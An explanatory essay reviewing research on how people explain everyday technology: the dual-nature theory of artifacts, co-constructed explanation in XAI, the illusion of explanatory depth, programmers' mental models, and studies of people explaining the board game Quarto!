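# How people explain everyday technology to one another, and what it implies for explaining AI systems

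## What does it mean to explain a piece of technology, and why do AI designers study it?

An everyday explanation of technology is a conversation in which one person helps another understand a device, a program or a game. Linguists, psychologists and education researchers study these conversations, and computer scientists now want their results too. Explainable AI (XAI) is research and tools meant to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems rely on calculations that even experts cannot follow, yet people use the outputs to decide on treatments, loans and jobs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. People have long explained machines to each other, and perhaps AI systems should give explanations in the same way.

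In an invented example, Mara is staying in Jonas's flat and asks how the radiator works. "Set it to 3 and leave it," he says. Mara nods, says the room is freezing, and turns the valve to 5. Jonas tells her that this won't heat the room any faster, because the number only sets the temperature at which the radiator shuts off. "Like the oven?" she asks. He says yes, and asks what she would do if she came home and found the place cold. She says she would leave it on 3 and wait.

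Jonas is the explainer here and Mara the listener (the research papers say "explainee"). He began with a partner model, a picture of what she knew, wanted and could follow, but he wrongly assumed she knew what the numbers meant. He found the mistake by monitoring, which means checking, by watching or asking, whether the listener understands. He learned little from her nod and much more from her hand on the valve. He then used scaffolding, which means he adjusted his help to what she could manage at that moment, in this case one sentence about the number. Mara contributed the idea of the oven. Researchers call this joint making of an explanation, turn by turn, co-construction.

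### How it works and what it is for

Jonas didn't mention that the head of such a valve contains a capsule of wax or liquid, which expands as the room warms and pushes a pin until the hot water stops flowing. He also didn't mention that people fit these valves to hold a room at a steady temperature without wasting fuel. How a valve works and what it is for are different kinds of fact, and the dual nature theory, from Delft University of Technology, rests on that difference.

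Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, start from two descriptions of the world, one of physical objects that interact through causes and one of agents that represent the world and act in it for purposes. A technical artifact, an object that engineers have designed, needs both. Physics has no place for function, because an artifact can perform its function well or badly. A leaking valve obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a sound one, so physics alone can't explain why the leak is a fault. But the valve also needs a physical structure that can carry out its purpose. Kroes, in *Technological Explanations*, gives the examples of a television set and a screwdriver, which are physical objects but count as technological objects only because people can use them as a means to an end.

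That claim is about complete descriptions, which explainers rarely want to give. De Ridder (2006), in *Mechanistic artefact explanation*, looked at how people answer "how does this thing work?" and found two strategies in Thomas Edison's patent for the phonograph. The top-down strategy splits the whole behaviour, recording a voice, into smaller ones. Speech makes a diaphragm vibrate, a point on the diaphragm dents a sheet of foil, and the cylinder under the foil turns and slides so that the dents form a spiral. The explainer then says which part performs each step. The bottom-up strategy starts with the parts and materials (the foil, the grooves, the screw thread on the shaft) and builds up to the recording. De Ridder argues that either can stand alone as an explanation. Engineers need the second, but the first is enough in most everyday settings, and more detail does not automatically make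 an explanation better. Jonas can therefore defend leaving out the wax. Both strategies explain only how the phonograph works. De Ridder treats why someone designed it, or wants to use one, as a separate thing to explain.

Software fits the original theory less well. Kroes and Meijers themselves remarked that computer programs share some features with technical artifacts and others with social ones, such as codes of law. Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024) rework the theory's two sides in *ARIadne*, a model for teaching about digital artifacts, and call them Architecture and Relevance. Architecture is how an artifact is built and how it works inside. For an instant messenger, that includes the servers, the data structures that hold messages and contact lists, and the encryption algorithms. Relevance is what the artifact is for and why it matters, including the purposes and values that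 people attach to it and the laws and habits that surround it. For the messenger, that includes the fact that friends now expect a quick reply.

Winkelnkemper and colleagues dropped the older word "function" because a description limited to functions would miss some of what people care about. Many people choose a messaging app for its privacy, for example, though privacy is not what the app is for. Such things also can't be learned by examining the object alone. Winkelnkemper and colleagues imagine aliens who find an Earth emptied of people but full of their machines. The aliens could measure everything and would still struggle to work out what much of it was for.

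Each side also helps explain the other. Messages pass through a central server, so a user can change phones and keep old conversations, but the provider can also read them. Public worry about this, heightened by Edward Snowden's disclosures, pushed companies to build in end-to-end encryption. A person needs to know the Relevance to say why the encryption is there, and the Architecture to say whether it protects anything. Even so, Winkelnkemper and colleagues do not ask every explanation to cover both. Engineers, for example, can discuss network protocols without mentioning friendship.

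In an example from *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020), a deep-learning system recommends a very unusual combination of further training as a job seeker's best strategy. The Architecture of this recommendation includes the records the system learned from and how it compares the job seeker with similar clients. Its Relevance includes what the job seeker stands to gain or lose by following the advice, and whose goal the advice serves. The system is optimising the mix of qualifications across a whole group of clients, which may not be the same as finding the best course for this person. The job seeker could read an accurate account of the algorithm without learning this. *Adding Why to What?* (Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues, 2023) makes the same division in AI decisions, between the logic of the algorithms and the severity and implications of the decision.

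### Why AI designers turned to human explanation

The case for learning from how people explain things goes back mainly to one long review, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Miller criticized most XAI research for relying on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Philosophers and psychologists had been studying explanation for decades, and Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications, drawing out four findings that he thought AI researchers had missed.

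People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They pick one or two causes, with some bias, and do not expect the full set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. An explanation is also social, because it is part of a conversation and is shaped by what the explainer thinks the listener believes. Miller illustrates these points with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. After two more questions, the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. In the Delft vocabulary, which Miller does not use, the user's objection moved the conversation from Architecture to Relevance.

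The second finding should make designers cautious. If people select causes in a biased way, a system that copies them will too, and the cause a listener finds easiest to accept need not be the one that contributed most to the outcome. Miller is more optimistic and argues that accounting for these biases can improve people's interactions with explanatory AI. His claim that human explanation is a place to start is modest and hard to dispute.

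Several designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) had tried to mimic how people, especially domain experts, explain things. Yet Rohlfing and colleagues cite a review of work on explainable agents in which 39 per cent of the studies drew on no theory of explanation.

Most XAI tools produce a single, fixed explanation. When a model turns down a loan application, for example, the tool prints a chart showing how much each input affected the result. These numbers are often Shapley values, which come from game theory. Every applicant gets the same kind of chart, once. Some researchers personalise the output by role or expertise, but Rohlfing and colleagues think this does not go far enough, because the system still settles on one explanation before the person has reacted. They also disagree with Miller, who describes explaining as a transfer of knowledge, which suggests that the gap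 to be filled is already known. For Rohlfing and colleagues, the two partners work out what needs explaining during the conversation, and it can change as they go. The job-seeker may first want reasons so that she can challenge the advice, and ten minutes later, knowing more about the health sector, want help with enrolling.

They call explaining a social practice, a familiar pattern of joint action in which each side has a role, and they express its core in symbols, slightly simplified here. C(t) is what the listener understands at time t. The explainer cannot observe C(t) and has to estimate it from nods, questions and mistakes. That estimate is M(t). G(t) is what the explainer wants the listener to understand. Monitoring means keeping M(t) up to date and comparing it with G(t). Scaffolding is whatever the explainer then does to reduce the gap. The goal also depends on t because it can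 change during the explanation. Jonas first wanted Mara to set the valve to 3, and a minute later he wanted her to know what the number meant. In these terms, a fixed explanation is one where M and G keep their starting values however the listener responds.

In 2020 this was a framework and a research plan with little direct evidence behind it. Rohlfing and colleagues do not specify which signals the explainer should read or how to compute the distance between M and G. They cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, but they class it as a study of interaction in general and say such findings need to be checked in explanatory conversations.

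The general idea has since spread. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, ask designers to decide who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes a successor to XAI called "Explanatory AI", which combines research on human explanation with generative models. When a system can hold a conversation, designers are no longer technically limited to a one-off chart.

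### Knowing that and knowing how

If an explanation aims at understanding, a researcher needs a way to tell whether the listener understood. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates two outcomes. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, and a factual question can test it. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something, and the natural test is a situation that calls for a decision. Jonas tested enabledness when he asked Mara about coming home to a cold room.

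Comprehension and enabledness both range from shallow to deep. The main example is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. It contains a loop, a block of instructions that repeats as long as a counter is above zero and lowers the counter by one each time. A beginner with shallow comprehension knows that the block repeats under that condition. With deep comprehension, she also sees that the block itself changes the counter that determines whether it repeats, and she may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her start the song at 77, while deep enabledness lets her fix the grammar by rearranging the lines and combining several loops.

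People can have enabledness without comprehension. Native speakers of English, for example, choose correctly between "I work" and "I am working" but mostly cannot say why. Buschmeier and colleagues think deep enabledness without deep comprehension is rare, at least for complex actions learned from an explanation, because flexible action usually needs some grasp of the concepts. They associate having both with agency, the ability to control and adapt one's digital surroundings. Their article is conceptual, reports no experiment, and presents the scheme as a heuristic. Its practical use is to show that factual questions alone are not enough to test understanding.

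### A board game in place of a machine

The 2020 framework and the two forms of understanding come mostly from researchers in TRR 318, a research programme at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany. These researchers mostly used a board game to observe how people explain technology.

Quarto!, a board game invented by the Swiss mathematician Blaise Müller, has a 4 by 4 board and 16 pieces. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, and every combination of these traits occurs once. A player wins by completing a row, column or diagonal of four pieces that share at least one trait. If the board fills up first, the game is a draw. On each turn, your opponent hands you a piece, you place it, and then you choose the piece your opponent must place.

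Terfloth and colleagues count games as technological artifacts because people invent them. They assign the pieces, the board and the rules to Architecture. Relevance covers why a move matters and how a player pursues a plan, for instance by treating some moves as attacks and others as defence. The two categories overlap somewhat, since the rule for winning also defines the players' goal. The difference between the two forms of understanding is clear in the game. If three tall pieces stand in a row and the fourth square is empty, a listener who can recite every rule but still hands over a tall piece has comprehension without much enabledness, because the opponent can now complete the row and win.

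The researchers chose Quarto! mostly for practical reasons. People ordinarily explain games to one another, so the task feels less like an exam. Almost anyone can learn Quarto! quickly, but its strategy leaves room for explanations to differ, and the subject is small enough for researchers to compare them. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Bridging the Dual Nature* that the game demands no specialist knowledge, so they could recruit widely for their later experiment.

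The researchers also kept the game out of the room. In the 2023 study, the explainers had time to learn the game beforehand, from a borrowed copy or online. They then sat at an empty table and were told to explain it so that the other person "would have a chance to win the game". The researchers wanted to hear which details the explainers would choose to put into words, and with the pieces in front of them, the explainers could have pointed instead. The empty table also left their hands free for gestures, which the team planned to analyse. The team excluded one session because the game was there by mistake.

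This control has drawbacks. Jonas discovered what Mara had misunderstood because he saw her turn the valve. The explainers in Paderborn and Bielefeld had to judge from faces and words alone, since nobody played until the explanation was over. The larger drawback is that these studies use a board game to stand in for technology. TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning*, a public summary of the work, counts algorithms among the technical artifacts that the theory covers, but how well a board game stands in for an AI system is open to doubt.

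## How well do people know the devices they explain, and how is that knowledge organised?

The Quarto! explainers could study the game until they knew every rule, but people who explain a radiator or a phone at home have rarely studied it, and they can't explain a mechanism they don't know. Psychologists have found that most people know much less about familiar devices than they think.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

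People believe they understand how things work in more depth than they do, and many notice only when they try to explain them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with sample explanations of a crossbow showing shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote out step by step how each one works. They also answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and finally read an expert's explanation.

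Participants first rated their understanding towards the upper end of the scale. Their ratings fell after they wrote an explanation and fell again after they answered the question. After reading the expert's account, they judged that their initial understanding had been shallow.

General overconfidence would not produce this pattern. Rozenblit and Keil ran similar tests on facts such as the names of capital cities, on film plots, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives than for devices. This is plausible, because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, and those who cook pasta every week can run through the steps, whereas people can use a zip without knowing how it works.

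Tests of actual knowledge agree with people's ratings of their own knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites earlier research in which many people, including some cycling experts, could not show where a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame go, even though all of those parts are in plain view.

Zemla and Corral suspected that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. Everyday English encourages this confusion, because someone who asks "how does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone rather than how its radio works. To test the idea, Zemla and Corral showed 329 undergraduates pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half the students saw the devices whole, and the other half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a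 car with the bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. The difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle.

People's knowledge of staplers had not changed, so more than a full point of the rating depended on what the picture brought to mind. A photograph of loose parts may also look daunting, so in a second experiment Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions about either mechanism or function. The mechanism questions again led to lower ratings. People seem to take their ability to use a device, which for a stapler is nearly perfect, as a sign that they understand its mechanism.

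That confusion can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function that anyone could mistake for a mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people misread the first rating question. If so, part of the later drop in ratings comes from people understanding the question better. But the crossbow examples should have limited this, because they showed participants what a rating of 7 required.

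### How much of the drop comes from explaining?

People reliably rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated this drop in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. The cause is less settled. The usual account is that a person who tries to explain a zip notices gaps in their knowledge of zips. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the five they had not. The effect also extended beyond devices, as people who had tried to explain a zip said they knew less about how snow forms.

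Explaining therefore seems to lower people's confidence more broadly. Someone may lower their rating for a zip because they found a gap in their knowledge of zips, or because they now feel less sure about everything. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that Meyers and colleagues collected all the second ratings on one page, which may have prompted people to compare the devices. But Wilson's own experiment, in which people explained six of twelve devices, gave much the same result, with ratings falling even further for the devices they had not explained.

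Some of the drop may also come from asking people to rate themselves twice. Meyers and colleagues note that people tend to give higher answers the first time, and may take a repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated. In two of their experiments, ratings also fell in a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything, though Wilson notes that they fell significantly less than among people who explained. Studies without such a group will overstate how much explaining lowers ratings.

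Wilson raises one more possibility, regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average on a second test. I don't expect it to explain much here, because it raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so the average across all participants should stay roughly the same.

### From function to mechanism and back

People who don't fully understand a device can still work out more about it, and a partner helps. The cognitive scientist Naomi Miyake showed how in 1986 by recording pairs of people as they tried to work out how a sewing machine makes its stitches. O'Malley, Draper and Riley borrowed the method to study how people use computers. Their paper, *Constructive interaction*, describes the basic setup, in which two people discuss something that neither fully understands, hoping to pool what they know.

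A sewing machine is a good puzzle for testing how well people know a device. The needle pushes one thread down through the cloth, and a second thread comes from a bobbin underneath. The stitch holds because the two threads interlock, yet neither has a free end that could pass through a loop in the other. Saying that the bottom thread goes through the loop describes the function but leaves out the mechanism, which is a hook that catches the loop and carries it all the way around the bobbin. This still doesn't explain what holds the bobbin in place, since it can't be attached to the machine in any way that would block the loop.

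Miyake described understanding as a descent of this kind. A mechanism explains a function, but it is made up of smaller functions, each of which needs its own mechanism. The pairs she studied alternated between feeling that they understood and finding that they didn't. The partner who had less to say at the time often helped by criticising the other's account. She analysed only a few conversations, closely, so her study shows how understanding can develop but gives little evidence of how often it develops that way. It does suggest that the illusion is so comfortable because someone who stops at a function finds nothing missing at that level.

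How much people need to know about a device's inner workings depends on what they are doing. Hale and Barsalou (1995) compared explanations that people gave while learning a system with those they gave while troubleshooting it, and found that the content differed. A guest who wants to warm a room with Jonas's radiator needs to know what the number on the valve means. If the room stays cold with the valve set to 5, the pin inside the valve may be stuck, and Jonas can help only if he knows about the pin.

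### A program and the problem it solves

Nancy Pennington, at the University of Chicago, studied how professional programmers organise what they know about a program. She began by observing that any set of instructions contains several kinds of information. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) uses a recipe for spaghetti carbonara as one example. The recipe has a goal, with smaller goals such as making the sauce, and an order of steps. A cook can also follow a single ingredient, such as the cheese, half of which goes to the table and half into the eggs. Some steps depend on conditions, such as when it is time to heat the bowl. No single way of writing the recipe makes all of this easy to see, which is part of why clear instructions are hard to write.

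Programs contain the same kinds of information, and Pennington wanted to know which kind dominates in a programmer's mind. In the first of two studies she summarised in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), 80 professionals with about ten years' experience read eight short programs, answered 48 questions and took a memory test in which they said whether a line had appeared in the program. They recognised a line faster when the line shown just before it came from the same block of steps, which suggests that they had stored the two together. They also answered questions about the order of steps faster and more accurately than questions about what the program was meant to achieve.

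For the second study, Pennington invited back the 40 programmers who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. They studied a 200-line program that helped to fit cables into a building under design. After a first reading, they again knew more about the order of steps than about purpose. After modifying the program, they did better on questions about purpose and worse on questions about order, and the shift was larger among those who had to think aloud as they worked. Pennington took this as a sign that the task mattered, not just the extra time. Her result fits Hale and Barsalou's, since in both studies people drew on different knowledge when they had a different task.

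Pennington distinguishes two "worlds" that a programmer has to model. In the program world, instructions compare lists of numbers and add some of them up. In the domain world, cables take up space in a building, which is why someone wrote the program. The program world is close to what Winkelnkemper and colleagues call Architecture. The domain world overlaps with what they call Relevance, but leaves out most of the values and habits they include in it.

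The best programmers kept moving between the code and the cables it dealt with. After working out a procedure in the code, they restated it in terms of cables, and if the result made no sense they went back to find their mistake. They also used what they knew about cables to predict what the code should contain, and then checked. The weakest programmers mostly focused on one or the other. Some followed the code in great detail but rarely asked why a step was there, and later got the larger purposes wrong. Others jumped from a variable name to a conclusion about the cables and made many errors, including a few "rather fanciful stories".

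Linking the two models helps because each can help a programmer find mistakes in the other. A programmer may misread a loop in a way that makes sense as code, and notice the mistake only on realising that the loop would then put more cables into a duct than it can hold. All of these programmers had plenty of experience, so experience alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But Pennington did not train anyone to cross-reference, so people may also cross-reference more because they already understand more.

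### When a shallow account reaches a listener

People who overrate what they know may confidently pass on a shallow account, but none of these studies tested that. Rozenblit and Keil's participants wrote for experimenters, and Pennington's programmers had no listener who needed to learn the program from them. The research on the illusion also gives some reason to doubt that explainers would stay confident, because people became less sure of themselves once they tried to explain.

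That safeguard may work only if the explainer tries to say how the device works. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment on political policies in which people who explained how a policy works lowered their ratings of their own understanding, while people who listed reasons for the policy did not. Likewise, someone who tells a friend what a phone setting is for and which way to switch it may never notice the gaps in his own knowledge. An experiment could test this by recording explainers' confidence before and after a real conversation and comparing it with what they knew.

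Further evidence that people can feel informed without being so comes mainly from viewers, not from partners in a conversation. In one experiment that Zemla and Corral cite, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely than people who had not. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews research suggesting that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. They see what happens and assume that they understand the mechanism. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust could make this worse, because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they consider the source an authority.

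Unlike a viewer, a listener in a conversation can ask how a part works and see whether the explainer has an answer. These studies did not examine whether listeners do this, or whether it protects them.

People who explain the board game Quarto! are mostly unlikely to overrate their own knowledge of it. The game has no hidden parts, and its rules are facts and procedures, which people can judge fairly well whether they know. Explainers could still overrate their grasp of the strategy, but when they leave out a rule, they are more likely to have forgotten it or chosen to omit it than never to have known it.

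## What do people say first, and how do they choose what comes next?

Someone who knows every rule of a game still has to decide where to begin explaining it. The rules all apply at once, but a speaker can only state them one at a time. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt called the problem of choosing an order the speaker's linearization problem. Someone giving directions can follow the route, but a board game or a radiator valve gives the speaker no such order to follow, so Jonas could have started with the number, the wax capsule or the heating bill.

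Scholars who agree that an artifact has an Architecture and a Relevance disagree about whether people need to understand one before the other. In 2023, Terfloth and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked which one people bring up first in conversation. They recorded explanations of Quarto! to find out.

### Coding what explainers said

The researchers recruited 24 pairs and kept 20. Most participants were students, and their average age was 25. The researchers met the two members of each pair separately so that they would not talk beforehand. The explainers had played five or six rounds on average, though some had played none, and seven had explained the game to someone before. Their explanations lasted 7 minutes 24 seconds on average, ranging from less than two and a half minutes to more than sixteen.

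Two coders marked which parts of every transcript addressed Architecture and which addressed Relevance. One explainer said that "these pieces have four properties" and that they are either tall or small. The coders marked this as Architecture because it describes the game's physical parts. Another explainer said "if I would start now I would have to hand you one [a piece]", which is also Architecture because it describes a step the rules require. A third explainer brought up the same rule as "what makes this game interesting", since you decide which piece your opponent places next, and the coders marked that as Relevance.

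The same rule can therefore belong to either side, depending on what the speaker uses it for. Relevance also included advice on strategy, remarks that the game gets harder as the board fills up, and one explainer's complaint that players always cause their own defeat by handing over the winning piece.

The coders found 605 segments about Architecture, a little over twice the 273 about Relevance. They gave a few segments both codes. When an explainer called Quarto! a variant of Connect Four, for example, the coders could read it either way.

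The two coders' agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but they had refined the coding manual together. Three people who did not know the theory used the same manual on three transcripts, and their agreement with the original coding was only 0.53. Terfloth and colleagues call this good, but it would count as moderate on the scale they use to label their other figures. Other coders would probably also find more Architecture than Relevance, though perhaps not in the same ratio.

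To compare conversations of different lengths, the researchers divided each one into 100 equal sections. In most explanations, Architecture dominated the first third. Relevance came up most in the middle third, but Architecture was still more common there overall. The mix varied a good deal between pairs, and one explainer never mentioned Relevance. Some listeners repeated back what they had understood, usually near the end, and they too talked mainly about Architecture.

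Terfloth and colleagues call this opening "laying out the tools". The explainer introduces the board and pieces early and can then refer to them when explaining why a move is dangerous.

### Why explainers started with the parts

The researchers also asked explainers for their reasons, using video recall, an interview in which explainers watch their own recorded explanation and say what they were thinking. A researcher watched each explanation on a live stream and noted scenes to ask about, such as misunderstandings and questions. The interview began as soon as possible afterwards, while the explainer's memory was fresh. The analysis covers only ten interviews because the team did not have a reliable technical set-up until the second half of the data collection. The researchers chose twenty scenes from these interviews, ten from the openings of the explanations and ten from after a turn to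 Relevance.

The explainers gave 28 reasons for opening with Architecture, and 26 of them came from the explainer's own plan, whoever the listener was. Most thought some facts had to come before others. Two said they could not explain the goal of the game until the listener knew the pieces. Others wanted the listener to be able to imagine the game, and one of them described the board as a smaller chessboard. Two listeners said early on what they wanted to know, but their explainers did not mention this in their reasons.

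The explainers gave 17 reasons for turning to Relevance later, nine based on what they thought the listener needed and eight on their own plan. Some listeners wanted to know how difficult the game was, and another wanted to hear about strategy. One could not see why a player would choose the opponent's piece, since this could mean handing over the winning one. The explainer had to talk about how each player tries to win, which is a matter of Relevance, because repeating the rule would not have answered the question.

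The explainers had only just met their listeners, so at the start they had little except a plan to go on. The results therefore don't show that people ignore their listeners at first and attend to them later. The counts are also less reliable than they look. One explainer could give several reasons, so the 28 reasons are not independent observations. And people who watch themselves on video may supply a sensible reason for something they did without thinking.

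One explainer described the pieces and their similarities in detail, which the coders counted as Architecture. Asked why in an interview, the explainer said that finding these similarities was what the goal of the game really meant, a reason the transcript could not show. An explainer can therefore have Relevance in mind while talking only about Architecture, and use it to decide which parts to spend the most time on.

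Some of this pattern may also be due to the game not being on the table. Some explainers were surprised by this, and Terfloth and colleagues accept that it may have influenced the openings "quite drastically", although they think the explanations were still natural. Someone explaining Quarto! at home with the box open might point to the pieces and go straight to how to win. We can't tell how much of the Architecture-first opening comes from having to describe an absent object until someone repeats the study with the game present.

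### The usual order of topics

Two codes can't distinguish a remark about the board from a remark about whose turn it is. Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues (2023) looked at the content more closely in *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations*. They recorded 51 pairs in the same research programme, with much the same instructions and again with no game in the room. They listed the 69 separate pieces of information that came up, such as "tall" or "the game takes ten minutes", and grouped them into ten blocks.

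| Block | What it contains | When explainers usually discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name Quarto! | At the very start, if at all |
| Parlour game | What kind of game it is | At the very start, if at all |
| Board | What the board is like | Early |
| Pieces | The four traits of the pieces | Early |
| Goal | Lines of four and how to win | After the board and pieces |
| Turns | What each player does in a turn | After the board and pieces |
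| Tips | Tactics such as blocking | Towards the end |
| Features | How long and how difficult the game is | Towards the end |
| Players | How many people play | At the start, at the end or both |
| Comparisons | Connect Four, chess, tic-tac-toe, Uno | At any point |

The order matches the one that Terfloth's team found, with the objects first and the advice last. Explainers also often mentioned the goal, the turns and even the tips briefly in the first half, before discussing them properly later. For example, a listener may hear early on that the game is about getting four in a row, although explainers say most of what they have to say about winning after describing the pieces.

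Comparisons have no fixed place in an explanation because explainers use them for different purposes. Connect Four, which can illustrate several aspects of Quarto!, came up in 61 per cent of the explanations. Uno came up in only one, when an explainer compared having to call out a win to announcing your last card in Uno. The listener anticipated the comparison and said "Uno" at the same moment.

Fisher and colleagues found hardly any fixed order within the blocks. They counted how often one item directly followed another, and most of the frequent pairs were opposites or near neighbours, such as square and round or vertical and horizontal. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that the listeners, who raised new topics in almost every conversation, may have kept changing the order. People seem to share a rough outline for explaining this game but vary the order of the details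 within it.

Explainers also left a lot out. On average they mentioned 49 per cent of the 69 items, and the most thorough mentioned 67 per cent. They preferred concrete contrasts to general headings. Every explainer said that pieces can be hollow or solid, but only a tenth of the explanations included "structure", the heading for that trait. A listener who hears "hollow or solid" knows what to look for on the piece, but would need "structure" explained. They also preferred the contrasts for height and shape, but used the word "colour" slightly more often than "light" or "dark".

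Fisher and colleagues treated an item as discussed in depth if one partner mentioned it more than five times. The rule that players choose the opponent's piece and the fact that a line needs four pieces each met this threshold in 28 of the 51 conversations. Choosing the opponent's piece is the rule that separates Quarto! from Connect Four, and it also puzzled the listener in the earlier study. An explainer can use the outline to decide when to introduce a rule, but how long the two people spend on it may depend more on how strange the rule is.

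The two studies used the same game, the same kind of instruction and mostly students. Together they suggest that the order of explanation is stable for Quarto! when nobody can see the game, but they can't show that people explain phones or washing machines in the same order. Two years later, Fisher's dissertation, *Adaptive Explanations* (2025), still described how explainers structure their content as under-explored.

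### Explaining a device and explaining a surprise

The Quarto! listeners knew nothing about the game and needed the whole game explained. Many everyday explanations begin instead when a device has just done something odd. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) distinguished these two situations after examining 73 cases of explaining from existing records. They were most interested in cases about complex systems or technologies.

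They describe explaining as more than making a statement, since the explainer also has to determine whether the learner is satisfied. They built two models from the cases: global explaining, which covers how a device works, and local explaining, which covers why a device, such as an intelligent system, acted in a surprising way.

If Mara asks Jonas how the radiator works, she wants a global explanation, and he can begin with the valve and its numbers. If she has turned the valve to 5 and the room is warming no faster than before, she wants a local explanation, and Jonas has to work out what she expected. She thinks of the valve as a tap that lets in more heat the further it opens, so he should start with that mistake. A description of all the parts might contain the answer, but she would have to find it herself.

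The architecture-first finding is therefore about global explanations. Participants were told to explain a whole game to a newcomer, which left little room for local explanations, although the listener who was puzzled about handing over a winning piece came close to asking for one. The distinction matters for AI because non-experts seldom ask how the whole system works. According to interview research by Liao and colleagues, cited in *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), these users most often need a local explanation when something surprises them. Someone whose navigation app suddenly directs them off the motorway probably wants to know about the traffic ahead before hearing how the app plans routes.

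Klein and colleagues also identified several mistaken beliefs about how people explain things and what makes an explanation help someone learn. Their own emphasis on a satisfied learner needs some caution, because the illusion of explanatory depth means that an explainer who stops as soon as the learner looks satisfied may stop too early.

### People say they want the purpose first

The Quarto! explainers mostly began with the parts, but when people are asked how an explanation should begin, most choose what the thing is for. McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked 160 adults in the United States what a teacher should teach first about a machine or a part of a plant or body. They could choose its function (what it is for) or its mechanism (how it works). Roughly nine in ten people chose function, as estimated from the coefficient in the researchers' statistical model.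 Choices did not differ significantly by whether people considered a machine or a living thing, or by whether they saw the content of the lesson or only a description of it.

McCarthy and Keil also tested whether these people chose functions simply because they liked them more. They gave 320 others a single explanation that contained both kinds of information and asked them to rate its order from 1 to 100. Half saw the function first and half saw the mechanism first. Each person saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the two. The function-first version still scored about 18 points higher.

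McCarthy and Keil suspected that people want function first because of a more general preference for hearing about the whole before its parts. You have to mention the car to say what an engine is for, and parts such as pistons and spark plugs to say how it works.

They tested this in two steps. First they left function and mechanism out altogether and asked only about levels. Most people wanted to hear about the whole before a part, and about a part before a part of that part. Then they set the two preferences against each other. When people had to choose between how the whole thing works and what one of its parts is for, they showed no clear preference. When the function belonged to a part of a part, most of them wanted the mechanism of the whole first. (The closing discussion describes this last result as no preference, but the reported figures show a significant one.)

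People therefore want to hear about function first when it describes the whole thing, and later when it describes a small detail. For a car, they would want to hear what it is for, then how it runs, and only then what a spark plug does.

McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Strong but wrong*, asked 60 adults about a wider range of beliefs. They again said that teachers should begin with function. They also thought that mechanisms are harder to learn than functions and that knowing a mechanism shows more knowledge. When asked which a teacher should cover if there was only time for one, those who considered machines had no clear preference, so people can evidently want to hear the function first without thinking it matters more.

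### Do explainers and listeners disagree?

These findings may differ because explainers don't start the way listeners prefer. An explainer has to retrieve the rules from memory, keep track of what has come up and avoid mentioning a piece before describing it. Starting with the parts makes this easier. The listener has none of these problems and may just want to know what all the detail is for. In the video recall, nearly all the reasons for the opening came from the explainers' own plans, which fits this account.

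But the people in the American studies were judging explanations, not waiting to learn something they needed. McCarthy and Keil asked them what a teacher should do, or how well a lesson was ordered. Many of them might also have started with the pieces if they had been asked to explain Quarto! at an empty table. Nobody has yet asked the same people both to explain a device and to judge the order of an explanation. McCarthy and colleagues suggest studying how people structure explanations spontaneously.

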